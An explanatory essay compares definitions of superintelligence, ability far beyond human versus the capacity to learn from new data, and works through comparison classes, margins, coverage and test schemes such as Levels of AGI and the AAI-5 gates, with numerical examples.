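# Defining superintelligence: ability far beyond human, or the capacity to learn from new data

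## Where the word came from and what a definition has to settle

Superintelligence means intelligence well beyond the human kind, and most people who use the word today are thinking of artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers use it in two technical senses. In the ability sense, a superintelligence is a system that performs far above humans in nearly all cognitive domains, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's widely quoted definition. In the learning sense, it is a system with a superior capacity to acquire new skills and knowledge from experience, whatever it can do at the start. The computer scientist Ilya Sutskever uses the word in roughly this way. Since September 2026, under Executive Order 14434, the US federal executive branch has also used "Super Intelligence" as its official name for everything that the statute calls artificial intelligence.

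People who outperform experts were usually quick students too, but a machine can be highly able without being able to learn, or learn quickly while starting with little ability. Imagine that an accounting firm buys two AI systems, nicknamed the Expert and the Novice. The Expert beats leading specialists in accountancy, law, chemistry, medicine and most other fields. On Monday a partner corrects five mistakes it has made about the firm's odd bookkeeping. On Tuesday it repeats all five, and it will still be making them next year, because it retains nothing from its work. The Novice can barely read a balance sheet on its first day. Within a week it has learned what takes a trainee a year, it retains all of it, and it is ready to start on tax law.

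The Expert is superintelligent in the ability sense, which the Novice isn't yet, but only the Novice is superintelligent in the learning sense. Two people could agree on everything the systems do and still apply the word differently.

### How a system can know a lot and retain nothing

The Expert is an exaggerated version of most current AI models. These are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. Typically, a program gives the network a passage of text with the next word hidden, compares the network's prediction with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights store what the network has learned. Developers then usually stop adjusting them and deploy a frozen model,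 one whose weights do not change while people use it.

A frozen model can still adapt temporarily. If the partner pastes the firm's bookkeeping rules into the conversation, the model may apply them correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means that the model adapts to material in the current input without changing its weights. The effect lasts only as long as the material stays in the input. Software can save notes from one session and feed them into the next, which prolongs the effect but still leaves the weights unchanged. Continual learning means gaining lasting new knowledge or skill during use without losing what the system had learned before. Avoiding that loss is hard because adjusting the weights for a new task can spoil the settings an old task relied on.

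Developers mostly compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An ordinary benchmark measures performance on the day of the test and isn't meant to measure how much better the same system would be after a month on the job. Suppose the Expert scores 95 out of 100 on the firm's work and stays there, while the Novice starts at 5 and gains 3 points a day. A test on day 10 would show the Expert ahead by 95 to 35, but the two would be level on day 30, and the Novice would lead after that if it kept improving. Capacity to learn is closer to the rate at which a system's scores rise than to its score on any one day.

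The related term artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. It too has several rival definitions.

### An old word and two old ideas

The word "superintelligence" is much older than the computer. Merriam-Webster's *Superintelligence* entry dates its first known use to around 1822. According to a University of Nottingham blog post on the word's history, its meaning shifted from the divine to the spiritual and then to the computational. A news database search described in the post found no use in the English-language press before 1977, when the word appeared in connection with *Michaelmas*, a science-fiction novel by Algis Budrys.

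The dictionary dates the word to the 1820s, so the mathematician John von Neumann did not coin it, though popular accounts often credit him. Business Today has him using it first in the early 1950s. The story seems to come from *John von Neumann*, an obituary in which his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The passage doesn't mention superintelligence or machines that out-think people. The novelist Vernor Vinge, who did much to popularise talk of a singularity, remarked in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann still appeared to be thinking of normal progress. Von Neumann has a better claim as an ancestor of the idea, since a timeline by Muehlhauser (2012) lists his 1948 remarks on "complication" in machines as a precursor of later ideas about self-improving AI.

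The two rival ideas now used to define the word have clearer origins. In the closing pages of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing set out a plan for a machine that learns. He thought a billion binary digits of storage would probably be enough to program a computer to pass for a human in typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

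Turing's solution was to program a child's mind and then educate it. He thought an adult mind came from its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience, and he hoped the initial state would be simple, like a new notebook with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. An experimenter would build a child machine, teach it, see how well it learned, then try another and compare the two. Turing likened this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection, and hoped it would be faster. Ranking machines by how well they learn from teaching already treats intelligence as the capacity to learn, at least while they are child machines.

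Turing also expected some readers to find the idea of a learning machine paradoxical, because a machine's rules are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it, and so should not change. He answered that the basic rules stay fixed, and learning changes only lesser rules that hold temporarily. He suggested the United States Constitution as a parallel. Present neural networks fit this description rather well, since the training procedure stays fixed while the weights change.

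Learning was also prominent when the field got its name. John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 funding application, which Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* quotes. They proposed to work from the conjecture that people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

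The ability sense took its modern shape ten years later, in the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". He argued that, since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that this would begin within the twentieth century.

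Good's definition mentions only what the machine can do, but learning features throughout his account of how it would work. He expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and he tried to explain its behaviour by modifying the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies, in which neurons that repeatedly fire together become linked. Learning is also presumably an intellectual activity, so a strict reading of "all the intellectual activities" would already disqualify the Expert, which can't retain new information.

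In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) brought the older word and Good's idea together, defining superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in practically every field. The definition leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community because, he argues, they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain does; for example, you can't have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Some pages later, Bostrom returns to Turing's plan for childlike learning, as one way to produce the software but not as part of the definition. Given enough computing power, the right learning rules, a suitable starting architecture and plenty of sensory input, a machine could learn from the adults and objects around it as a child does.

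The wording then moved further towards results. In *FAQ*, a set of answers posted online in August 1998, Bostrom wrote "greatly outperforms" where the paper has "much smarter than". His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted by Business Today, describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" across virtually all domains. "Smarter" could cover a brilliant beginner, whereas "cognitive performance" more naturally describes what a system can already do. The comparison also changed, from the best human brains to humans. The book allows for a collective superintelligence made up of many coordinated reasoners, which fits poorly with the earlier treatment of organisations.

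So both ideas are decades older than the present dispute. But Turing, and Bostrom in 1998, treated learning chiefly as a way to build a machine that could do what adults do or more. Defining superintelligence as the capacity to learn is a further step.

### What a definition has to settle

Good's and Bostrom's definitions convey roughly what they meant, but neither specifies a test. An operational definition states which observation or test would show that the term applies. Turing gave an early example. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game, because defining "think" by common usage would mean settling the question by Gallup poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator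 goes wrong as often as before. If interrogators misidentify the players in 30 games out of 100 when a man plays, a machine that produces about 30 errors in 100 has matched him.

Turing replaced his original question, whether machines can think, with the imitation game, which he called "closely related" to it. A critic can therefore accept the result of a game and still deny that the machine thinks. The same objection would apply to a test for superintelligence, but a test lets people who disagree about a machine agree beforehand on what would count against their view.

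Any such definition has to specify a comparison class, the humans the system is measured against. Good chose the cleverest individual. An average adult would be a far lower standard, and humanity as a whole a far higher one, since a system could outperform every living mathematician individually and still prove fewer theorems in a year than all of them together. The Novice needs a comparison class as much as the Expert does, because learning faster than the best student anyone has ever taught is a higher standard than learning faster than an average trainee.

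The definition also has to list the tasks, or at least set the coverage, meaning the share of domains in which the system must excel. Merriam-Webster counts an entity that surpasses humans "in overall intelligence or in some particular measure of intelligence", and a chess program would qualify under the second criterion. Good required superiority in all intellectual activities and Bostrom in practically every field, so a single persistent weakness would disqualify a system under Good's wording but might not under Bostrom's. If superintelligence means the capacity to learn, coverage concerns what the system could learn to do, which is harder to list in advance.

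A definition also has to settle the margin, or how far above the comparison class the system must score. "Far surpass", "much smarter" and "greatly exceeds" don't give a number. In Turing's game the margin is zero, because the machine only has to match a human. For a learner, the margin might be a ratio, such as needing a tenth of the practice that a good human student needs.

A definition also has to specify resources, because they can decide whether a system qualifies. Good supposed that computers' basic pulses would eventually be about a million times faster than the brain's. Taken at face value, that figure means a machine gets through as many steps in one minute as a brain does in almost two years. Whether a merely fast mind qualifies could therefore depend on whether the machine and the human expert each get an hour or the same number of steps. For learning, the resources include experience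 and whatever the designers built in, and the quantity of interest is skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gains for a given amount of both. The quality of teaching also matters, because a learner that gets explanations is not being tested under the same conditions as one that gets only a yes or a no. Turing observed that if a teacher can only reward and punish, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so he wanted other channels, such as orders in a symbolic language.

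Finally, the definition has to specify when to assess the system, because the examiners on day 10 and day 60 rank the Expert and the Novice in opposite orders, though both measure correctly. It also has to specify what counts as part of the system. If the Expert is only a set of frozen weights, it retains nothing. But if the system includes the developer's training procedure, and the developer collects the partner's five corrections and trains on them before releasing the next version in the spring, then the Expert does learn from its work, although a few months later and with a good deal of human help.

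## Superintelligence as ability far beyond human

The usual starting point for the ability sense is Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which tentatively defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually ...". Bostrom called this a rough characterisation.

In Bostrom's 2014 definition, "humans" could mean average adults or the best human minds. An average adult cannot read a chest X-ray, draft a patent application or solve a differential equation, so a program with the skills of a competent professional in every field would greatly outperform average adults in almost all of them, without being the best at anything. In 1998 Bostrom compared the machine with the best human brains, and the same program would fail that standard in every field. He presumably meant the higher standard in 2014 too, since the book's next chapter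 compares superintelligences with the best current human minds.

Bostrom puts no number on "greatly" or "virtually all". In the later chapter he loosens "virtually all" to "many very general cognitive domains", which could mean half of them, and concedes that this is still quite vague. His words "of interest" limit the domains to complex cognitive tasks that matter to humans, so a superintelligence wouldn't have to outperform bats at interpreting sonar, which they do better than people.

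Like the 1998 version, the definition leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. It also doesn't mention learning. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom writes that a capacity to learn would be integral to the design of any system intended to reach general intelligence, but that is a view about how to build such a system. The definition wouldn't exclude the accounting firm's Expert unless learning is itself one of the domains of interest.

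### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a particular person's brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times normal speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of work in just under nine hours.

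A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. This is a much higher bar than the best human mind, because Bostrom loosely treats companies, countries and even humankind as cognitive systems. He says that increasing the world's population by half would fall far short of it. MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with present-day technology and a million times the population, would qualify. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have about 700,000 of them alive at the same time.

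Bostrom defines collective superintelligence relative to an early twenty-first-century baseline. He needs to specify a period because the human population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, so humanity might already be close to superintelligent by a Pleistocene standard.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom suggests that its intelligence would surpass ours by at least as much as ours surpasses that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. He also points to people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise simple tunes though their minds otherwise work normally. If a human can lack one specific talent, there may be talents that every human lacks, and a mind that had them could do things nobody now can.

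These forms suit different work. Speed helps most when each step of a long task depends on the last, while a collective does best when it can divide the task. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact online. Someone running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. Quality is harder to compare this way because it isn't obvious what ten times the quality would be.

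Bostrom argues that any form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so they can all indirectly achieve the same things. He notes that this is also true of present-day humans if they eventually build a superintelligence. Humanity would therefore already be superintelligent under a definition based on indirect achievement, so a definition based on ability has to refer to what a system can do directly.

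### Chalmers's ladder

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is far beyond human level, and he suggests it might be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A mouse is presumably much further below us than a chimpanzee, so this margin is wider than Bostrom's.

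In Chalmers's mouse comparison, how far AI++ must exceed human intelligence depends on the scale. Suppose that a mouse scores 1 and the cleverest human 1,000. If "as far beyond" means an equal difference, AI++ begins at 1,999, roughly double the human score. If it means an equal ratio, AI++ begins at 1,000,000. Chalmers acknowledges that almost any argument for an intelligence explosion will fail if one rescales the measure, for instance by taking logarithms, so he considers only measures that fit reasonably well with intuitive ones.

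Chalmers also assumes that speed and intelligence are independent, so making a mind faster, with no other relevant change, does not make it more intelligent. An emulation running a million times faster than the person it copies is clearly a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's terms, but it stays at the lowest of Chalmers's levels, even if that person was the cleverest alive.

Chalmers defends the step from AI+ to AI++ with Good's argument about machines that design better machines. He notes that the argument assumes each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If returns diminished instead, a 10% improvement might lead to a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the halving continued, intelligence would level off about 21% above its starting point. The result could be a machine more intelligent than any human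 but not a superintelligence in Chalmers's sense.

### How recent wordings differ

Later authors mostly keep the structure of these definitions but change the comparison class or the margin. Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Reply* drops the mouse comparison from his own definition and refers only to intelligence of far greater than human levels. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, describes the hypothesis it opposes as the claim that self-improving agents quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human". This combines an undemanding comparison class with an enormous margin, and it needs a scale on which one mind can be a hundred times as intelligent as another. IQ is not such a scale because it places people relative to an average set at 100, so a person with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as the average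 person.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the term for a mind much more capable than any human at almost every problem of prediction or "steering", their word for choosing actions that bring about an outcome. They exclude problems where there is little room to improve on human performance. This exception is sensible, because without it a machine could fail to qualify just because it can't play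 noughts and crosses much better than a competent adult.

AI companies have defined the term less consistently. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI described superintelligence as future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. This compares superintelligence with AGI rather than with humans, and people dispute what AGI means. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in July 2025 that Meta defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. That definition covers every ability but doesn't require any particular margin. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reserve the term for a general system that outperforms every human across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Those tasks include learning new skills, so the Expert probably wouldn't qualify.

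| Wording | Comparison class | Margin | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | Best human brains | Much smarter | Practically every field |
| Bostrom, 2014, main definition | Humans | Greatly exceeds | Virtually all domains of interest |
| Bostrom, 2014, later chapter | Best current human minds | Greatly outperforms | Many very general domains |
| Chalmers, AI++ | Most intelligent human | As far as from mouse to human | A single overall measure |
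| Thorstad, describing the singularity hypothesis | Average human | Orders of magnitude | A single overall measure |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | All humans | Significantly outperforms | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Any human | Much more capable | Almost all prediction and steering problems with room for improvement |
| Altman, Brockman and Sutskever | AGI | Dramatically more capable | Not stated |
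| Zuckerberg | Human intelligence | Any lead | Every way |
| Morris and colleagues | Every human | Any lead | Wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning |

A system slightly better than every human at everything would meet the definitions given by Zuckerberg and by Morris and colleagues, but not those given by Bostrom, Chalmers, or Yudkowsky and Soares. The *Statement* is meant to influence law, so more would depend on its word "significantly" than on the similar terms in the other definitions, but like them it gives no number for how much better a system must be.

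### Hard cases

Bostrom uses the chess program Deep Fritz as an example of what his definition excludes, because it is smart only at chess. Some people drop this coverage condition. *Is superintelligence here already*, a forum post, concludes that AI has already far surpassed human intelligence because AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, quickly reached "superintelligent levels" in all three games. The same reasoning would also count a pocket calculator as superintelligent. When a system excels in only one domain, Bostrom includes the domain in the name, so a system vastly better than the best human minds at engineering alone would be an "engineering superintelligence".

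Systems that are superhuman in only a few broad fields are harder to classify, because the result depends on how the fields are counted. A machine might far outclass everyone in mathematics and programming but be ordinary at medicine, law and negotiation. It would lead in two of five domains, or 40%. If mathematics and programming were each split into eight branches, the same machine would lead in 16 of 19 domains, or 84%. A definition that uses a phrase like "virtually all domains" therefore needs an agreed list of domains.

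A system can fail the coverage condition and still be important. Bostrom describes a machine that is below human level in most respects but uses its talent for coding and AI research to begin recursive self-improvement. It would not be a superintelligence when the process started, but it could become one.

A million copies of a human-level worker would not qualify as superintelligent through numbers alone. Each copy would only match a human. To qualify as a collective, they would have to vastly outstrip every current cognitive system, but they would add only about 0.0125% to a world of eight billion people, and Bostrom has already ruled out an increase of 50%. Unlike new recruits, the copies would need no training and could work around the clock, but they would also share the same blind spots.

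Speed and quality change the result more than number does. If each copy ran ten thousand times faster than a person, the group would do as much work as ten billion people, and each copy would already be a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, combined speed, quality and number in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of what he prefers to call "powerful AI", each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and working at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a group looks like a collective superintelligence if the copies can divide up the work.

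Dividing up the research may be the hard part. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* claims, based on four lists of major advances, that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He attributes this to the difficulty of organising and absorbing so much research. Others reply that earlier scientists made the easier discoveries, and that nobody would expect a scientific establishment of eighteenth-century size to match today's rate of progress. The commenter only outlines his data, so they don't settle much. But if either explanation is right, a million times as many researchers would make far fewer than a million times as many discoveries.

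In 1998, Bostrom excluded large companies from his definition of superintelligence. By 2014, he was willing to count a firm as a system with collective intelligence, though one that would need an extreme improvement to become superintelligent. According to the reading-group notes, one weakness of companies is that they can't react to events faster than a human can. If someone steals chewing gum from the retailer Target, an employee can react at once, but only at human speed. Any extra intelligence the company contributes went into its procedures over the months or years before the theft.

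The remaining case is a machine that is better than any person but not better than all of humanity. Chalmers calls this AI+, and reserves AI++ for a machine that exceeds the most intelligent individual by a sufficient margin. The *Statement*'s "all humans" could mean each human separately or all of them working together. Suppose a machine designs better drugs than any living chemist, but the pharmaceutical industry as a whole still produces as much as 5,000 such machines would. The machine outperforms all chemists on the first reading but falls far short on the second. Its owner could close the gap by running 5,000 copies, provided they don't interfere with each other. Whether the machine counts as superintelligent would then depend on how much hardware the owner can afford, unless the definition specifies how many copies make up one system.

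### Can one intelligence greatly exceed another?

All of these definitions assume that one can rank minds. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and many researchers attribute this to a general intelligence they call *g*. Others regard *g* as a statistical artefact. Chalmers points out that these correlations may not hold among machines even if they hold among humans, so a machine's skill at calculation would be poor evidence of its wisdom.

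*Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), a review of Bostrom's book, complains that the book does not define intelligence as clearly as engineers define precision. Engineers long ago built tools that could make other tools, and the new tools were more precise than anything people could make by hand. One could call this "superprecision", and the term would be clear because engineers define precision by the tolerance to which they make a part. The review argues that, without a comparable definition of intelligence, Bostrom can draw on different facets of it and combine them into worst cases.

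Bostrom's definition can avoid part of this problem, because it concerns performance in domains and does not strictly need a single quantity. If a machine scores 90, 80 and 70 in three domains where the best human scores 60, 50 and 40, the machine comes out ahead under any weighting, and no theory of general intelligence is necessary. But if the machine's third score drops to 30, anyone who gives that domain more than three quarters of the total weight will rank the human first. A definition that required superiority in all domains would therefore not need weights, but Bostrom's "virtually all" does. "Greatly" also requires a scale within each domain. Chess has one, since players win or lose, but there is no agreed unit of social skill.

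Chalmers has a more ambitious reply, which replaces "intelligence" in his argument with two specific capacities, *G* and *H*. *G*, which might be programming ability, must be self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more *G* are proportionately better at creating systems with still more *G*. *H* is something people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning, and large enough increases in *G* must always bring small increases in *H*. If people can build a system with more *G* than they have, and nothing intervenes, *G* will grow from one generation to the next and *H* will grow with it.

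This approach requires establishing the link between *G* and *H* separately for each capacity. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. He relaxes the requirement in two ways. The link need only hold for some type of system that designers could go on building, and *G* may be tied to the ability to create systems with *H* rather than to *H* itself. This seems to me the right kind of reply, but it helps his argument more than it helps define "superintelligence", because a list of capacities that have each grown enormously is not a rule for when to call the system that has them superintelligent. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2012) similarly borrows the term AI+ but appeals less to a "notional scale of intelligence".

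### Better equipment or better thinking

Another objection grants that machines will outperform people but denies that this makes them more intelligent. A clerk can do more sums with a calculator, but nobody thinks the calculator has made the clerk more intelligent. Speed, memory and the ability to run many copies might likewise be just better equipment for ordinary thinking. The equipment is certainly better. In his book, Bostrom puts the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 operations a second and that of a modern processor at about two billion.

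One reply is that the definition concerns performance, so the source of an advantage doesn't matter. If a machine takes a minute to draft a treaty that would take the best diplomats a year, it has outperformed them whether or not it is cleverer than they are. Chalmers's stipulation that speed isn't intelligence doesn't contradict this, because he would only be using a different word for the machine.

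Bostrom also argued, on the website Edge, that machines may have superior architectures and learning algorithms, and that these "qualitative" advantages, though harder to predict, may matter more than processing power and memory. A comparison with animals gives this view some support. He thinks human brains probably have less raw computing power than those of some larger animals, such as elephants and whales, so greater computing power cannot be what sets people apart. Vinge made a similar point in 1993, when he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

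The line between equipment and quality isn't sharp, however. People can hold only four or five items in working memory. Bostrom suggests that a mind with a much larger working memory might grasp at a glance relationships that people can only work out by slow calculation. More memory is equipment, but grasping things that quickly is much of what people mean by being clever.

A person with pencil, paper and enough time could carry out every step of a computer's program, so a defender of the objection can still correctly say that nothing a computer does is strictly beyond human reach. But the person could carry out the steps without understanding the answer, and would take far longer than the computer. At one step a second, without sleep, the person would need about 63 years to carry out the two billion steps the processor completes in one second.

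## How the ability threshold is tested

Testing whether a system greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains requires exact rules for which domains count, which humans to compare it with, how large its lead must be and how many of the domains it must lead in. Most published definitions specify only one or two of these. The most detailed scheme specifies nearly all of them, but also adds requirements about self-improvement that go beyond ability.

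### Outperforming 100% of humans

The *Levels of AGI* framework by Morris and colleagues rates a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. A Level 1 system equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled human. Levels 2, 3 and 4 begin at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a Level 5 system outperforms all humans. Morris and colleagues place AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, at Level 5 for that one narrow task. A system that reached Level 5 over a wide range of non-physical tasks would be an artificial superintelligence (ASI).

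The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so examiners would compare a system's written English with that of people who are literate and fluent. Even so, it is hard to show that a system beats 100% of them. Suppose a system outperforms everyone in a random sample of 1,000 negotiators. The examiners can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of negotiators are better than the system. In a profession of a million people, up to about 3,000 could still beat it. Examiners therefore have to test the system against the best people, who are easy to identify in chess but much harder to identify in negotiation or teaching, where nobody keeps a reliable ranking.

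The framework doesn't come with a benchmark. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being consistent across all tasks. Showing that a system falls short of a level is easier, since examiners only need to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Nobody can list every task in advance, so Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding to. Once a system passes most of the new tasks as well, they argue, its remaining failures will be too specialised to matter in practice.

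*Levels of AGI* tests learning as well as existing ability, because its tasks for a general system include learning new skills. Morris and colleagues argue that developers can't prepare a system for every use in advance, so a general system has to be able to learn. But they leave open whether particular tasks, such as this one, should be compulsory. If learning were compulsory, the accounting firm's Expert could not count as an ASI. If it were just one of 20 tasks and the pass mark were 95%, the Expert could still qualify by passing the other 19.

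### Much better than the best humans

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach various milestones, describes ASI as "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". As at Level 5, the AI must effectively outperform all humans, since anything that beats the best humans beats everyone. Unlike Level 5, this definition also requires a large margin.

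The group's earlier *Takeoff Forecast*, part of AI 2027, required superiority at "every cognitive task", so a system that fell short on one task would not have qualified. It also has a milestone for a superintelligent AI researcher, which needs to be vastly better than the best human researcher only at AI research. This milestone is easier to test because the examiners need experts from only one field.

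*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher threshold. An ASI must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, each group working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It should also finish perhaps ten or more times faster. For example, a group of 20,000 would put in 200,000 working years, and the system would have about one year to produce a better result.

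Like Bostrom's early twenty-first-century baseline, the 2010 date stops the standard from rising as people get better tools and textbooks. Together with the time limit, it also prevents the experts from matching an ASI by building one first. But no one could actually test the experts under these conditions, so examiners would have to estimate what they would have achieved, perhaps from what a large research field achieved in a real decade.

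Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in a comparison may use tools, including AI tools. They suggest that the answer may depend on the task. For example, when testing whether a self-driving car is safe enough, comparing it with a driver who has ordinary driver-assistance technology may be more informative than comparing it with an unaided driver. But if the humans may use the system being tested, they can match it by copying its answers, so no system could pass.

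### The gates for AAI-5

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes the most explicit test. The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by the energy they can extract. Chojecki's scale ranks autonomous AI (AAI) from AAI-0 (fixed automation) through AAI-4 (full AGI) to AAI-5 (superintelligence). To reach AAI-5, a system has to meet six conditions, called gates, on the same set of tasks.

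The first gate concerns ability. Examiners sort the tasks into families, which correspond roughly to domains, with at least five tasks in each. They score every attempt from 0 to 1, and give the same tasks to expert teams (or the best existing automated systems) under the same constraints. For each family they then calculate a standardised margin, *m*:

*m* = (system's mean score − experts' mean score) ÷ standard error of the difference

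The standard error indicates how far chance could have shifted the measured lead. The examiners calculate it by taking the standard deviation of the system's leads on the individual tasks and dividing by the square root of the number of tasks. The system counts as superhuman in a family if *m* reaches a cut-off they announce in advance. Chojecki suggests 2, which is roughly the usual 95% standard for statistical significance.

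Coverage is the share of families in which the system reaches the cut-off, and the gate requires it to be at least 95%. With 20 families, that would be 19. But the gate also requires the system to reach the cut-off in every family, so all 20 are needed. Chojecki acknowledges this in a remark and keeps the 95% figure "as a reminder".

*m* is problematic because it depends on how many tasks the examiners use. Suppose a system averages 0.82 in medicine, the expert team averages 0.80, and the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences is 0.10. With 25 tasks, the standard error is 0.02 and *m* is 1, so the system fails. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 0.01 and *m* is 2, so the system passes with the same lead. With 2,500 tasks, a lead of only 0.004 would be enough to pass.

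So *m* measures how confident the examiners can be that the system is ahead, but "greatly exceeds" refers to the size of the lead. If a great lead means at least 0.10, the examiners can correct this by subtracting 0.10 from the measured lead before dividing by the standard error. A system that leads by 0.02 would then get a negative *m*, and adding tasks would make it more negative.

Requiring success in every family also makes the gate stricter than it looks. If a system is truly ahead in all 20 families, its *m* might average 3 in each over many repeated tests. In any one family, chance would still push *m* below 2 about one time in six. If chance affects each family independently, the system would pass all 20 only about 3% of the time. More tasks per family would mostly solve this by raising the average *m*.

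| Gate | Requirement for AAI-5 |
|---|---|
| G1: Superhuman coverage | *m* reaches the cut-off in every family |
| G2: Curvature | Self-improvement does not slow down in at least 80% of families, and slows only slightly in the rest |
| G3: Coordination, embodiment and world model | At least 0.9 on each, though software-only systems may skip embodiment |
| G4: Economic dominance | At least 0.9 on a score for work completed per dollar |
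| G5: Innovation | At least 0.8 on an index of new tools and successful self-revisions |
| G6: Link-step leaps | Overall score at least two fixed steps above the AAI-4 score |

For G2, the examiners track how much the system's score rises for each unit of resources it spends on improving itself. They want this rate to hold steady or increase. Because scores can't go above 1, the examiners first stretch the scale near the top. On one of the two scales that Chojecki offers, halving the gap to 1 counts as the same amount of progress whether the score goes from 0.50 to 0.75 or from 0.98 to 0.99. G6 uses the same scale. If each step halves the gap and the system's overall score was 0.92 at AAI-4, it would need to reach 0.96 after one step and 0.98 after two.

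G5 rewards a system for finding and adopting new tools, and for revising itself in ways that raise its scores on new tasks. To check that a new tool caused an improvement, the examiners disable the tool and see whether the gain disappears.

AAI-5 therefore combines the two senses of superintelligence. The overall score is a weighted geometric mean of up to ten scores, including one for memory and one for self-revision, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. The Expert never revises itself, so it would score zero even if it beat every expert team. The Novice would fail G1 on its first day. A system with perfect scores would also fail, because it would have no room for the improvements that G5 requires.

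Chojecki's experiments are synthetic. They show how the calculations work but don't establish where any real system stands.

### Passing on average and failing on coverage

A system's average score and its coverage of domains can lead to opposite results. In a hypothetical test with 20 domains, the best human expert in each domain scores 70 out of 100, and the examiners define a great lead as at least 10 points. A new system beats the best expert in 17 domains, 14 of them by at least 10 points.

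| Domains | System's score | Best expert's score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| 3 | 74 | 70 | 4 |
| 3 | 55 | 70 | −15 |

The system averages 82.35, an average lead of 12.35 points over the best experts. If the examiners apply the 10-point margin to the average, it passes. If they require that margin in 95% of the 20 domains, it fails, because it needs 19 domains and has that margin in only 14 (70%). It would fail even if any lead counted, because it leads in only 17 (85%).

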